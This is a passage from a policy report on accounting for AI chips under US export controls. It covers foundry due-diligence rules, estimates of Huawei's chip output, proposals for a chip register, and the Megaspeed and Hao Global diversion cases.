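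TSMC's production records could have been perfect throughout. By the committee's account, TSMC made the dies and shipped them all to Sophgo, which had ordered them but was not the real customer. A Merkle root would not have helped, because the list of dies was presumably accurate. Identifiers would have made the investigation easier, since the number in a Huawei chip could be traced to a production lot and then to a buyer. To catch the diversion while it was happening, someone would have had to ask Sophgo what it had done with millions of AI dies. If Sophgo had really used that many, it would have had servers and customers it could show.

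### What foundries now have to check

BIS changed the rules in January 2025, and its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries had been unable to catch such orders. BIS's earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but a customer could stay just under that number and have another company build the dies into a more powerful product. The customer's contract could also forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

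A foundry must now presume that any logic die made on a 16/14-nanometer or finer process is a restricted AI chip, which needs a license for export to anywhere in the world. The 2025 rule gave it three ways around this:

- The chip comes from a designer that BIS has approved, or one that counts as "authorized" because it is based in Taiwan or an allied country, has no Chinese parent and agrees to provide information about itself.
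- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer transistors than the limit.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the number of transistors.

The 2025 rule's limit is around 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year and whether the chip has HBM, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Nvidia's A100, another 7-nanometer chip, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters. At the same density, the 665-square-millimeter die in Sophgo's order would have about 43 billion. That is below the old warning level but above the new limit, so the 2025 rule would probably have stopped the order if the transistors had been counted honestly.

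The rule also requires foundries to tell BIS every quarter which restricted chips they made for authorized designers, including the model and the quantity sold. They don't have to report this for approved designers, and the original list of 33 approved companies includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. BIS therefore gets numbers for the newer customers, which it considers riskier, but not for the companies that design most of the world's AI chips. Extending the requirement to approved designers would give BIS most of the initial production data that chip accounting needs.

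For a while it was unclear whether the rule still applied. Its worldwide license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export controls that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House committee feared that foundries could take this announcement as permission to ignore the checks, though it believed that TSMC and others were still following them. BIS continued to administer the system, and its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026.

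A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry checks and tightened them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Even if the number of transistors is confirmed, the foundry now needs a license when the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Lee, *US closes AI chip "fast track" through Southeast Asia*, South Korea's Electronic Times, 2026). This doesn't apply if the designer itself has approved or authorized status. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia and ordering dies that each stay below the transistor limit.

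A front company in Taiwan or an allied country could still try to hide who owns it. BIS relies mainly on the foundries to find such companies, and they must complete a questionnaire on each authorized designer. CSIS, whose authors include a former TSMC lawyer, doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce the rules. It also points out that the rules affect ordinary chips, because a foundry may be unable to export a harmless 14-nanometer chip if nobody acceptable will vouch for it.

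### Output that foreign registers don't see

SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei in China and doesn't report its output to any foreign regulator. Published estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ severalfold, partly because they count different things:

| Estimate by | What it counts | 2025 output | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | All Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | McGuire |
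| People familiar with Huawei's plans | AI chips | 300,000–400,000 | McGuire |
| SemiAnalysis | Finished Huawei AI chips | 200,000–300,000 | McGuire |
| SemiAnalysis | Huawei AI dies | Up to 1.5 million | McGuire |
| Mizuho Securities | Ascend 910A, 910B and 910C chips | 700,000 | TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) |

McGuire treats 400,000 as the high end of the public estimates, although Mizuho had published an estimate of 700,000 seven months earlier. Mizuho's figure includes older single-die chips, which may explain part of the difference.

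Estimates based on factory capacity are no more precise. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. If SMIC used 5 percent of those wafers for Ascend dies, fit 80 dies on each, and had a 30 percent yield, which is Mizuho's estimate for the 910C, it would make about 650,000 working dies a year. If it used 10 percent of the wafers and had a 50 percent yield, it would make about 2.2 million. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei can rule out either figure.

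Yield also depends on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters, while the 910C used two of about 665, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change. In the simplest model, where the share of good dies falls exponentially with area, a process that yields 30 percent on the larger dies would yield about 48 percent on the smaller ones. Because more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, SMIC would get about 69 good dies per wafer instead of 24. An outsider who used last year's ratio of good dies to wafers would get an estimate that was too low by almost a factor of three.

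The TSMC dies make it even harder to tell what SMIC has made. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs acquired in China since early 2024. Each 910B contains one die and each 910C contains two, so these chips required 1.9 million dies. If Heim is right that TSMC made nearly three million, its dies alone could have been enough for all of these chips, with about a million left over for losses and storage. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of them. Huawei's own production targets for 2025 and 2026 include dies already in stock, according to a Bloomberg report on the technology blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society. Huawei's sales in a given year are therefore a poor guide to what SMIC made that year.

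ChinaTalk also lists about 1.2 million chips from nine Chinese companies other than Huawei, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, though these chips are weaker and supply less than a quarter of the computing power. It estimates that Chinese companies have supplied 904,000 H100e in total, with a 90 percent range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the width of that range, 540,000 H100e, equals 3.29σ, the smallest diversion that an inspector could reliably detect. To detect a smaller one, a treaty inspector would need SMIC's test logs and a count of the dies in Huawei's warehouses.

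## Registers of sales and transfers

A packaging plant's records end when the chips leave the plant. A chip register is a database that tracks them from there, with an entry for each chip listing its number, its current holder and every transfer since production. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the lack of such records a primary problem for export enforcement, because BIS has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips should be. Without a register, an inspector can count the chips in a data center but cannot tell whether any of them should be somewhere else.

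### The life of an entry

A chip's entry in the register begins when the chip passes its final test at the packaging plant. The plant reports the identifying number in the silicon, the model and the date, and names Nvidia as the owner. The chip may stay in the plant's warehouse for weeks, so the entry also needs a field for the company that physically has it.

Nvidia then sells the chip to a server maker. Nvidia reports the sale, and the server maker becomes the recorded holder only after it confirms that the chip arrived. The server maker builds eight chips into a machine and reports the machine's serial number together with the eight chip numbers, so that one later report can record the transfer of all eight. When it sells the machine to a cloud company, both companies report again. When the chip fails some years later, the cloud company reports it as scrapped, a recycler confirms the destruction,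 and the entry closes.

Reports from both seller and buyer are worth the extra paperwork because the seller wants the chips out of its name, while the buyer doesn't want to answer for chips it never received. Suppose a server maker reports shipping 125 servers with 1,000 chips, and the cloud company confirms receiving 124 servers. The eight chips in the unconfirmed server stay in the server maker's name until someone explains where they are. If only the seller reported, all 1,000 chips would move to the cloud company's name, and the gap would appear only when someone counted the servers.

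A dishonest buyer could accept a delivery and never confirm it. The seller would then remain responsible for chips it no longer has, so it would have good reason to require confirmation in the contract, for example by refusing warranty service until the buyer confirms.

Double reporting fails when both sides lie. If a distributor reports a sale to a front company and the front company confirms it, the entry will look correct. The Sophgo case had the same problem one step earlier in the supply chain. A register would still give investigators the front company's name and a list of chip numbers to ask for, but they would have to follow up.

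### Who answers for a missing chip

Belfield's rule that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip has precedents in earlier proposals, which differ in where that responsibility starts and stops.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a paper on how governments could check the training of large AI models, proposes tracking chips before they are finished. Packaging plants are less concentrated than leading chip factories, so wafers and dies have to travel, and the last holder of a wafer or die would be responsible for its loss. This chain of responsibility would continue until the chip reached its final owner. Under CNAS's proposal, if an owner could not present a chip, BIS could investigate previous owners as well, visit the owner's premises, or order a stop to the owner's purchases of more chips. That order would hurt a company that needs new chips every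 year, but not a front company that planned to buy only once.

Last-holder responsibility is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to prove what anyone intended. Much of US export law depends on what a company knew. For example, the license requirement for data centers that took effect in November 2026 applies when the exporter has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will serve certain customers. Under a last-holder rule, the regulator would only have to show that the register lists a company as the chip's last holder and that the chip is missing from its rack.

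The rule is also harsh on an honest owner who has been robbed, since the owner loses the chips and must also pay a fine. But if the rule excused theft, owners could report thefts that never happened. Shavit would have owners update the register when chips break, and the body running the register could investigate whether an owner was lying if a large number of that owner's chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition. An owner could get around that by falsely reporting a few chips lost at a time, so the regulator would have to add up each owner's losses over several years, as nuclear accountants do with their inventory differences.

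### Who reports, and to whom

The other main disagreement is over who must file the reports and who receives them. The table compares five proposals. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, looks at what the US executive branch could do with its existing powers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) updates the think tank's earlier paper.

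| Proposal | Who reports | Which chips | Who runs it | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Each holder from the factory to the final owner | AI chips in data centers; small individual purchases may be exempt | A consortium of governments | Random checks of chips, data center inspections |
| CNAS, 2023 | Exporters, then owners when chips are resold, destroyed or lost | Exported chips under US controls | BIS | Random checks at short notice |
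| Convergence Analysis, 2024 | Two or three US vendors, then anyone who transfers a chip | High-end AI chips | BIS | Loss of access to US supply chains |
| Belfield, 2024 (published 2025) | Makers, sellers and resellers, starting with as few as six companies | State-of-the-art AI chips | The US and its allies | Random audits from factories to data centers |
| CNAS, 2025 | Whoever exports, reexports or transfers ownership | Controlled chips outside the US | BIS | Software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China |

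The small number of companies is the best argument that a register could start soon. Belfield names Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, all large firms that could easily track their chips. Together they would cover most production and much of the final ownership. But the list has no server makers or distributors, and smuggled chips have to pass through somebody between Nvidia and the final owner. In the alleged $2.5 billion server scheme, a register with only those six companies would have recorded the chips leaving Nvidia but none of the later transfers. The list also leaves out AMD and Broadcom, but Belfield offers it as a minimum, and makers, sellers and resellers would all report in the full version.

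Convergence Analysis thought that BIS could start with even fewer companies, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips in 2024. Most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access. The 95 percent figure covered only chips for sale, so it left out chips like Google's TPUs. Leaving out chips that their designer keeps does little harm if the register is meant to catch resale, but it would make the register useless for a treaty, since Google's own stock would be one of the largest in the world.

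The choice of which chips to register also matters more over time. A register limited to "state-of-the-art" chips would eventually stop covering chips that still work, because the meaning of the term changes as technology improves. Export controls use fixed performance thresholds, and CNAS expected a growing share of AI chips to exceed them as products improved. A register tied to the controls would therefore grow even if no one changed its scope. It would still cover few of the world's chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that state-of-the-art AI chips were less than 1 percent of chips made on the most advanced processes, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

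CNAS and Convergence Analysis wanted to avoid waiting for Congress. In 2023 CNAS suggested that BIS require a license for AI chip exports, normally approve it, and make reporting a condition. BIS already required exporters of certain high-performance computers to report on them after shipment. By 2025 CNAS proposed a direct duty to notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership, again under existing powers, along with location checks by software. Convergence Analysis had rejected hardware features a year earlier because it considered them hard to build and probably easy to bypass. Belfield would postpone them until the register and the audits are running.

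The proposals written for treaties, the If Anyone Builds It draft and Scher and Thiergart's, rely less on company reports and more on monitoring and inspection. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register, but Belfield is one of their co-authors, so his plan partly develops theirs and is not an independent proposal.

Ansari rates the feasibility of these methods in a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. He grades a register as "near-term", the second-best of four grades, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Software that checks a chip's location gets the same grade. Two related methods, customs data analysis and physical inspection, get the top grade, "currently deployable", although inspections take a lot of labor and cannot run continuously. Ansari supports the register by citing Shavit's figure that fewer than two dozen factories could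 make chips on the relevant processes in 2023. The small number of factories makes it easier to create entries, but helps less with keeping them up to date, which depends on hundreds of resellers and owners.

### What US law already records

The United States already collects parts of such a register in several places. Exporters of controlled chips file an electronic declaration for a shipment, giving the buyer, the classification of the goods, the quantity and the value. The declaration doesn't have to list the chips' serial numbers, although the export filing for a used car must include its vehicle identification number. Export rules also require companies to keep transaction records for five years and produce them if BIS asks. An investigator can use these records to reconstruct a chain of sales one company at a time, as long as every company in the chain still exists and is willing to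 answer.

Exporters also need a license for some destinations, and the application gives BIS the buyer and the intended use before anything ships. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement covers exports to these countries from the United States, shipments to them from other countries, and transfers within them. BIS decides each application on its merits.

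Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the license if someone files reports on the sale. Morrison Foerster reads this as a duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, so a foreign distributor that passes chips to an American company's data center in Malaysia could have to report. Two years earlier, Convergence Analysis had found no precedent for the US government requiring reports on transfers between two companies abroad. The new duty applies only in five countries and only to American recipients, who are probably not the buyers that worry BIS most. But BIS now has a working example that it could extend.

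The same rule covers rented computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and confirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore legally rent one in another country. Now anyone who ships chips to a data center needs a license if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip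 servers.

If a data center begins serving such customers after the chips are sold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if, as Morrison Foerster notes, whoever has the chips took no part in the original export. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt, but this exemption also depends on reporting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

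Here is roughly what the US government receives at each point where a register would have an entry:

| Event | What the government receives |
|---|---|
| Sale between two companies inside the US | No report |
| Export to a country that needs no license | Export filing |
| Export to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | License application and export filing |
| Transfer to a US-based company's data center in Malaysia | Report in place of a license |
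| Resale in Japan between two Japanese companies | No report |
| Rental of 700 H100s in Japan to a Chinese company | No report |
| Rental of 2,000 H100s in Japan to a Chinese company | License application |
| Chip fails, is scrapped or stolen | No report |

The first row may describe the largest gap. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and a buyer there can take delivery of servers without any government record and later export them illegally. Because no export was declared, there is no record to compare with the foreign customs entry. A register that covers only exported chips, like the one CNAS proposed in 2023, would also miss these servers. Belfield's and Shavit's registers would include them because they start at the factory and cover domestic owners.

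Resale abroad leaves little trace in US records unless a license is required. Other governments have some of the missing information. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for high-performance US AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, and in November 2026 its trade ministry was checking whether chips that a company called Speedmatrix had brought in were later reexported lawfully, according to EconoTimes. The check covers one company in one country and compares the chips brought in with those that left and those that should still be there.

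A company can lease many chips without triggering the license threshold, which applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones that share their work and data as one system. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators can use 3,500, and no operator needs a license if it has no other such customer. A register of owners wouldn't show this, because renting out a chip doesn't change who owns it. To cover rentals, each entry would have to name large tenants, and cloud companies would have to update the register far more often than they buy or sell hardware.

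The BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so an American chip in a Chinese data center may have a valid license. To tell such a chip from a smuggled one, an investigator needs a record that links the chip's number to the license it shipped under, which the export filing doesn't do.

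### Secrecy and small buyers

A full register would list how many chips each company has and when it got them. Competitors and stock traders would pay well for that information, and Nvidia would not want its customers to see one another's orders. A government could reply that it already receives much of this in license applications, and that a register shows who owns a chip but not what the owner runs on it. The government could also keep less data by having TSMC or Nvidia hold the full list, publish a Merkle root, as described for production records, and answer questions about particular chips. An inspector could then confirm a serial number they already have, but nobody could work out how many chips a company holds in total without seeing all the entries. An agency that wants totals therefore has to hold the sensitive data, and protecting it then depends on the agency's own security and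 the law on who may see the files.

Chips in military use are harder to register. A government may accept a foreign body knowing how many chips a commercial cloud company has, but not how many are in an intelligence agency's data center. Shavit's proposal requires a directory that every party trusts, and no party will trust it if the others have left out their secret sites.

A register could burden small buyers with paperwork and intrude on individuals' privacy, since a person who buys one accelerator would have their name in a government database. Shavit replies that data center operators buy nearly all of these chips, because the chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling. These companies already keep track of their hardware, and the few individual buyers can be exempt. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer from its proposed checks as long as that part of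 the market stays small.

If purchases of up to eight chips were exempt, a smuggler could buy one eight-chip server at a time. Moving 10,000 chips this way would take 1,250 separate buyers, which would be difficult but possible for a network that already uses shell companies. CNAS mentions an existing export rule for low-value shipments that forbids splitting an order to stay under the limit, but acknowledges that smugglers would ignore it. It would be safer to exempt small buyers only from checks and later reports, and still have the seller record the chip numbers and the first buyer in the register. If 400 of those chips then turned up in one data center, investigators could trace them to 50 or more small purchases and look for connections between the buyers.

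### The agency's budget

BIS would have to run most versions of a register, and it is a small agency. Its budget in mid-2025 was $191 million, and the White House had asked for $313 million for the following year. CNAS calculates that three reported smuggling cases probably earned the smugglers about $140 million, while BIS had roughly $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. According to CNAS, BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on foreign buyers in 2021, covering all controlled products, not just chips. Convergence Analysis thinks an executive order could create a register at once but could not pay for it, since Congress controls the money.

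A register is cheap compared with these sums. CNAS estimates that a pilot would cost less than $1 million, mostly for the one-time cost of the database, with existing BIS staff doing the checks. The full program would cost about $11 million a year, including $9.9 million for three people in a central office and one in each of 30 offices abroad, at $300,000 each with overheads. Ten times as many inspections would add less than $1 million. As a cross-check, CNAS scaled down a recent BIS program, which had 114 new positions and cost $37.6 million, to 33 people and again got about $10.9 million.

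That estimate covers the cost of checking chips but doesn't seem to allow much for resolving reports that disagree. Suppose 10 million chips change hands in a year, in lots of 100. If the two sides' reports fail to match in 1 percent of those 100,000 transfers, staff would have 1,000 discrepancies to settle, as many as all the foreign checks BIS made in 2021. A phone call would settle most of them. But if nobody has time to make the calls, a dishonest company's false report can pass for a clerical error, so funding for staff matters more than funding for the database.

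CNAS argues that more enforcement would pay for itself, because several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to penalties above $200 million, more than BIS's annual budget. The argument is optimistic when the offender is a shell company with no assets, but more convincing for large firms, which can pay and also file most of the reports.

BIS's workload is also growing because the November rule brings license applications from five more countries and from data centers that rent to Chinese customers. These applications go to BIS, although it did not write the rule alone. According to the agency's announcement, BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

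### Foreign distrust of an American register

Most AI chips depend on American technology somewhere in their design or production, and the United States uses this to apply its export law to chips made and sold abroad, under its foreign direct product rule. Convergence Analysis sees expanding that rule as the way to make foreign companies report their transfers, since those that refused could lose access to American supplies. It expects substantial resistance from allies, because a US agency would be collecting data on deals between their own companies.

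In the November rule, BIS uses threats to get other countries to cooperate. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system among the possible consequences. These threats may get governments to file reports, but they are less likely to produce the accurate reports that chip accounting depends on.

Other proposals would let foreign governments keep their own records. CNAS suggests that the US encourage nine countries, including India, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, to check buyers themselves. BIS would train them, and a trade agreement might be the reward. Countries sometimes set up their own controls, as Malaysia did with its permit system. If each country kept a register in the same format, two governments could compare their entries for the shipments between them without seeing each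 other's domestic sales.

Belfield's proposal relies on countries wanting continued access to new chips. Only countries that track their chips and meet agreed safety rules could go on buying large numbers of the newest ones, and since chips go out of date within a few years, a country couldn't stock up and leave. He concedes that, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this would divide the world into countries that may have the technology and countries that may not, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He also thinks the international agency overseeing AI would more likely begin with American allies, without China.

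That would be enough for export enforcement, which aims to keep the chips out of China. A treaty that includes China needs a register that Beijing accepts, and it is hard to imagine Beijing reporting its stock to the US Commerce Department. One option is Shavit's consortium of governments. Another, proposed by Ramiah and colleagues and listed by Ansari, is a global register on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party, including Washington or Beijing, can quietly rewrite. But the ledger can't show whether a chip is in the building named in its entry.

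## Diversion cases from 2023 to 2025 and where the records failed

The closest thing to a public account of one owner's AI chips comes from Bloomberg. In December 2025 it reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported far more chips than Nvidia's staff had seen at Megaspeed's sites. A year later nobody has publicly explained the difference, and the company is under criminal investigation. In the other cases from 2023 to 2025, in Houston, Tampa and Singapore, prosecutors say that buyers lied about who would use the chips.

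### Who Megaspeed is and what it bought

Megaspeed was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until 7Road split it off in 2023. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reports that 7Road sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, according to the article, that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

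Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and it has not said where the money came from. It rents chips to customers that include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. US rules allowed such rentals at the time.

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) describes more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix received between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of the chips came from Aivres, a California server maker. A corporate data firm identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2023. Nvidia needs a license to sell to Inspur, but legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres can buy freely because it is based in the United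 States.

One import entry, from June 27, 2024, covers $25.4 million worth of servers flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The goods description mentions H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China until the United States restricted it too. The importer's address is a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. Companies often register at an address where they don't work, so this proves little, but it meant that an investigator could not trace the servers from the import record.

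### Filling in Megaspeed's account

The public figures fill only some of the lines of the accounting equation:

| Entry | What is public |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | Probably none, since the purchases began after the 2023 split |
| Receipts | At least 136,000 chips by November 2025 |
| Shipments to others | No figure |
| Recorded losses | No figure |
| Found in data centers | Only a few thousand of the newest chips |
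| Found in warehouses | Nvidia inspected them but gave no total |

The receipts come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes Bloomberg's findings. More than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest line at the time, so Megaspeed should have had at least 68,000 of them. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand when they visited the company's data centers, according to inventory details Nvidia gave to US officials. That leaves about 60,000 Blackwells that Nvidia's staff did not see there. Epoch AI, summarizing the same reporting, puts the shortfall at tens of thousands of chips.

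The import total may be too high. It combines two countries, so a chip that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would count twice. A server that went abroad for repair and came back might also count twice, and an importer who listed dies instead of chips would have doubled the number of Blackwells. But even if every Blackwell appears twice in the data, Megaspeed should have had 34,000, far more than a few thousand.

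Bloomberg and The New York Times also reached very different totals for Megaspeed's purchases. Bloomberg found that the company made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, which would put those weeks alone above $2.3 billion. The New York Times found less than $2 billion for the whole year to June 2025. The two used different trade databases, and Bloomberg included Indonesia, which may explain the gap. Investigators would need to resolve the difference before accusing anyone.

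Many of the chips may have been in storage. A permit system for chip exports to Southeast Asia was due to start on May 15, before the Trump administration dropped it, and a company that hurries to buy before a deadline can easily end up with more chips than racks. By December most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months, which is longer than the usual wait of one or two quarters but not impossible. Nvidia said that it had also inspected Megaspeed's warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the chips in storage accounted for all those missing from the data centers.

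Megaspeed could also have sold some chips to another cloud company. Such a sale could be legal, depending on the buyer and the country, and it wouldn't appear in the import data.

### What Nvidia and Megaspeed answered

Nvidia has consistently denied that there is evidence of smuggling, though its wording became more careful. In October 2025 a spokesman said staff had visited that week and found Megaspeed running "a small commercial cloud". In mid-November the company said the chips were "where they are supposed to be". By mid-December it had identified "substantially" all of the products and planned to visit again.

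Chips can be counted individually, so accounting for "substantially all" of them is a weaker result than it would be for material at a plutonium plant. If 1 percent of the 136,000 chips were missing, that would be 1,360 chips, and 5 percent would be 6,800. The description of a small cloud is also hard to reconcile with $4.6 billion in hardware unless most of it was not running. The chips could have been in warehouses, or the company could have sent them elsewhere.

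Megaspeed, which owned the chips, said that it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and referred further questions to Nvidia. But Nvidia was describing chips that its partners had shipped, and Aivres, which had the sales records for most of them, did not respond to The New York Times.

Even the list of sites to search was in dispute, because the data centers Nvidia described to Washington differed from those Megaspeed described publicly and privately. A 2024 investor presentation in Mandarin promoted a very large cluster "in a specific area". Bloomberg then found a Chinese company with the same branding that advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai, for work on restricted Nvidia chips. The advertisements don't prove that the chips were there, but they would give an inspector a reason to ask about a site missing from the list.

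### What the US government knew, and when

American officials were suspicious of Megaspeed long before newspapers were. In September 2024 a BIS official visited the company's data center in Malaysia and was concerned to find Nvidia equipment still in boxes, because some smugglers show inspectors their chips and then ship them on. The officials had no conclusive evidence. The boxes alone were weak evidence, since Megaspeed's large deliveries had begun less than three months earlier, and CoreWeave said it needed about that long to install new chips.

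The Commerce Department had opened its investigation that year but did not ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed until May 2025. With a register, the department would have had those records on the first day of the investigation. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police carried out a check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang.

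The customs data nevertheless show another batch of Blackwells arriving in November 2025. A server maker may have shipped chips it had bought earlier from Nvidia, or Megaspeed may have moved its own chips from one country to the other. Chip numbers would immediately show which happened, because the numbers of chips Megaspeed already owned would already be in its name.

### The inquiries of late 2026

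Nvidia's counts of Megaspeed's chips came from a seller with an interest in the result, which is a reason to want a second, independent count.

The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no reports of charges against the company as of November 24. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix, to its Entity List. Selling them goods covered by US export rules now requires a license, which the department will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not claim that any chips had been diverted.

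One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips. McGuire, the analyst who compiled the estimates of Huawei's output, doubts that the listing can stop sales of chips made abroad, because it lacks a footnote that earlier listings included. BIS rejects this reading and points to existing rules that cover all advanced AI chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

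Singapore has been investigating since February 2025. According to the government's account in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the police and customs suspect false declarations in purchases of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and want to know whether the servers then went elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of any offense by Alice Huang. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that the investigation of the company was continuing, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is separately comparing what Speedmatrix brought in with what left.

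Days later, a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, was reported to be at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. Its maker, Gigabyte, said on November 30 that the rack was a licensed sample shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) could not confirm how it reached China. If Gigabyte is right, the export papers were in order and the record went wrong after the rack arrived in Malaysia. One rack is a tiny part of 136,000 chips and may be unrelated to Megaspeed's own purchases, but it is evidence that a particular machine was where it should not be, which a total cannot provide.

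Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance (The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The census could settle much of the matter, depending on how the firm does it. A convincing census would start from the serial numbers of the chips that Aivres and the other sellers shipped, because Megaspeed's own purchase records may be incomplete. The firm would then read the serial numbers from the chips themselves, covering every site on the same day so that nobody could move chips between sites during the count.

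The chips may also have moved since Nvidia last checked. Bridge Data Centers, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, has ended its contract with Megaspeed at a site in Malaysia and given the 68.4 megawatts reserved there to another cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, and a Blackwell server draws more, so 68.4 megawatts could have run at most about 55,000 of the 136,000 chips. Megaspeed had other sites, so this doesn't prove that any chips were missing. But any chips it ran at Bridge have since had to move or change owners, and the records need an entry for each change.

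Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary, and American investigators are examining its ownership. If they conclude that it was really a Chinese company, the sales would have broken the rules even if every chip is in its declared rack in Malaysia.

### Hao Global in Houston

In the Houston case, Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department made the case public that December and said that Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the money came by wire transfer from China.

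The Wire China reports that, according to the plea agreement, Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 of these chips from Lenovo for around $160 million. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

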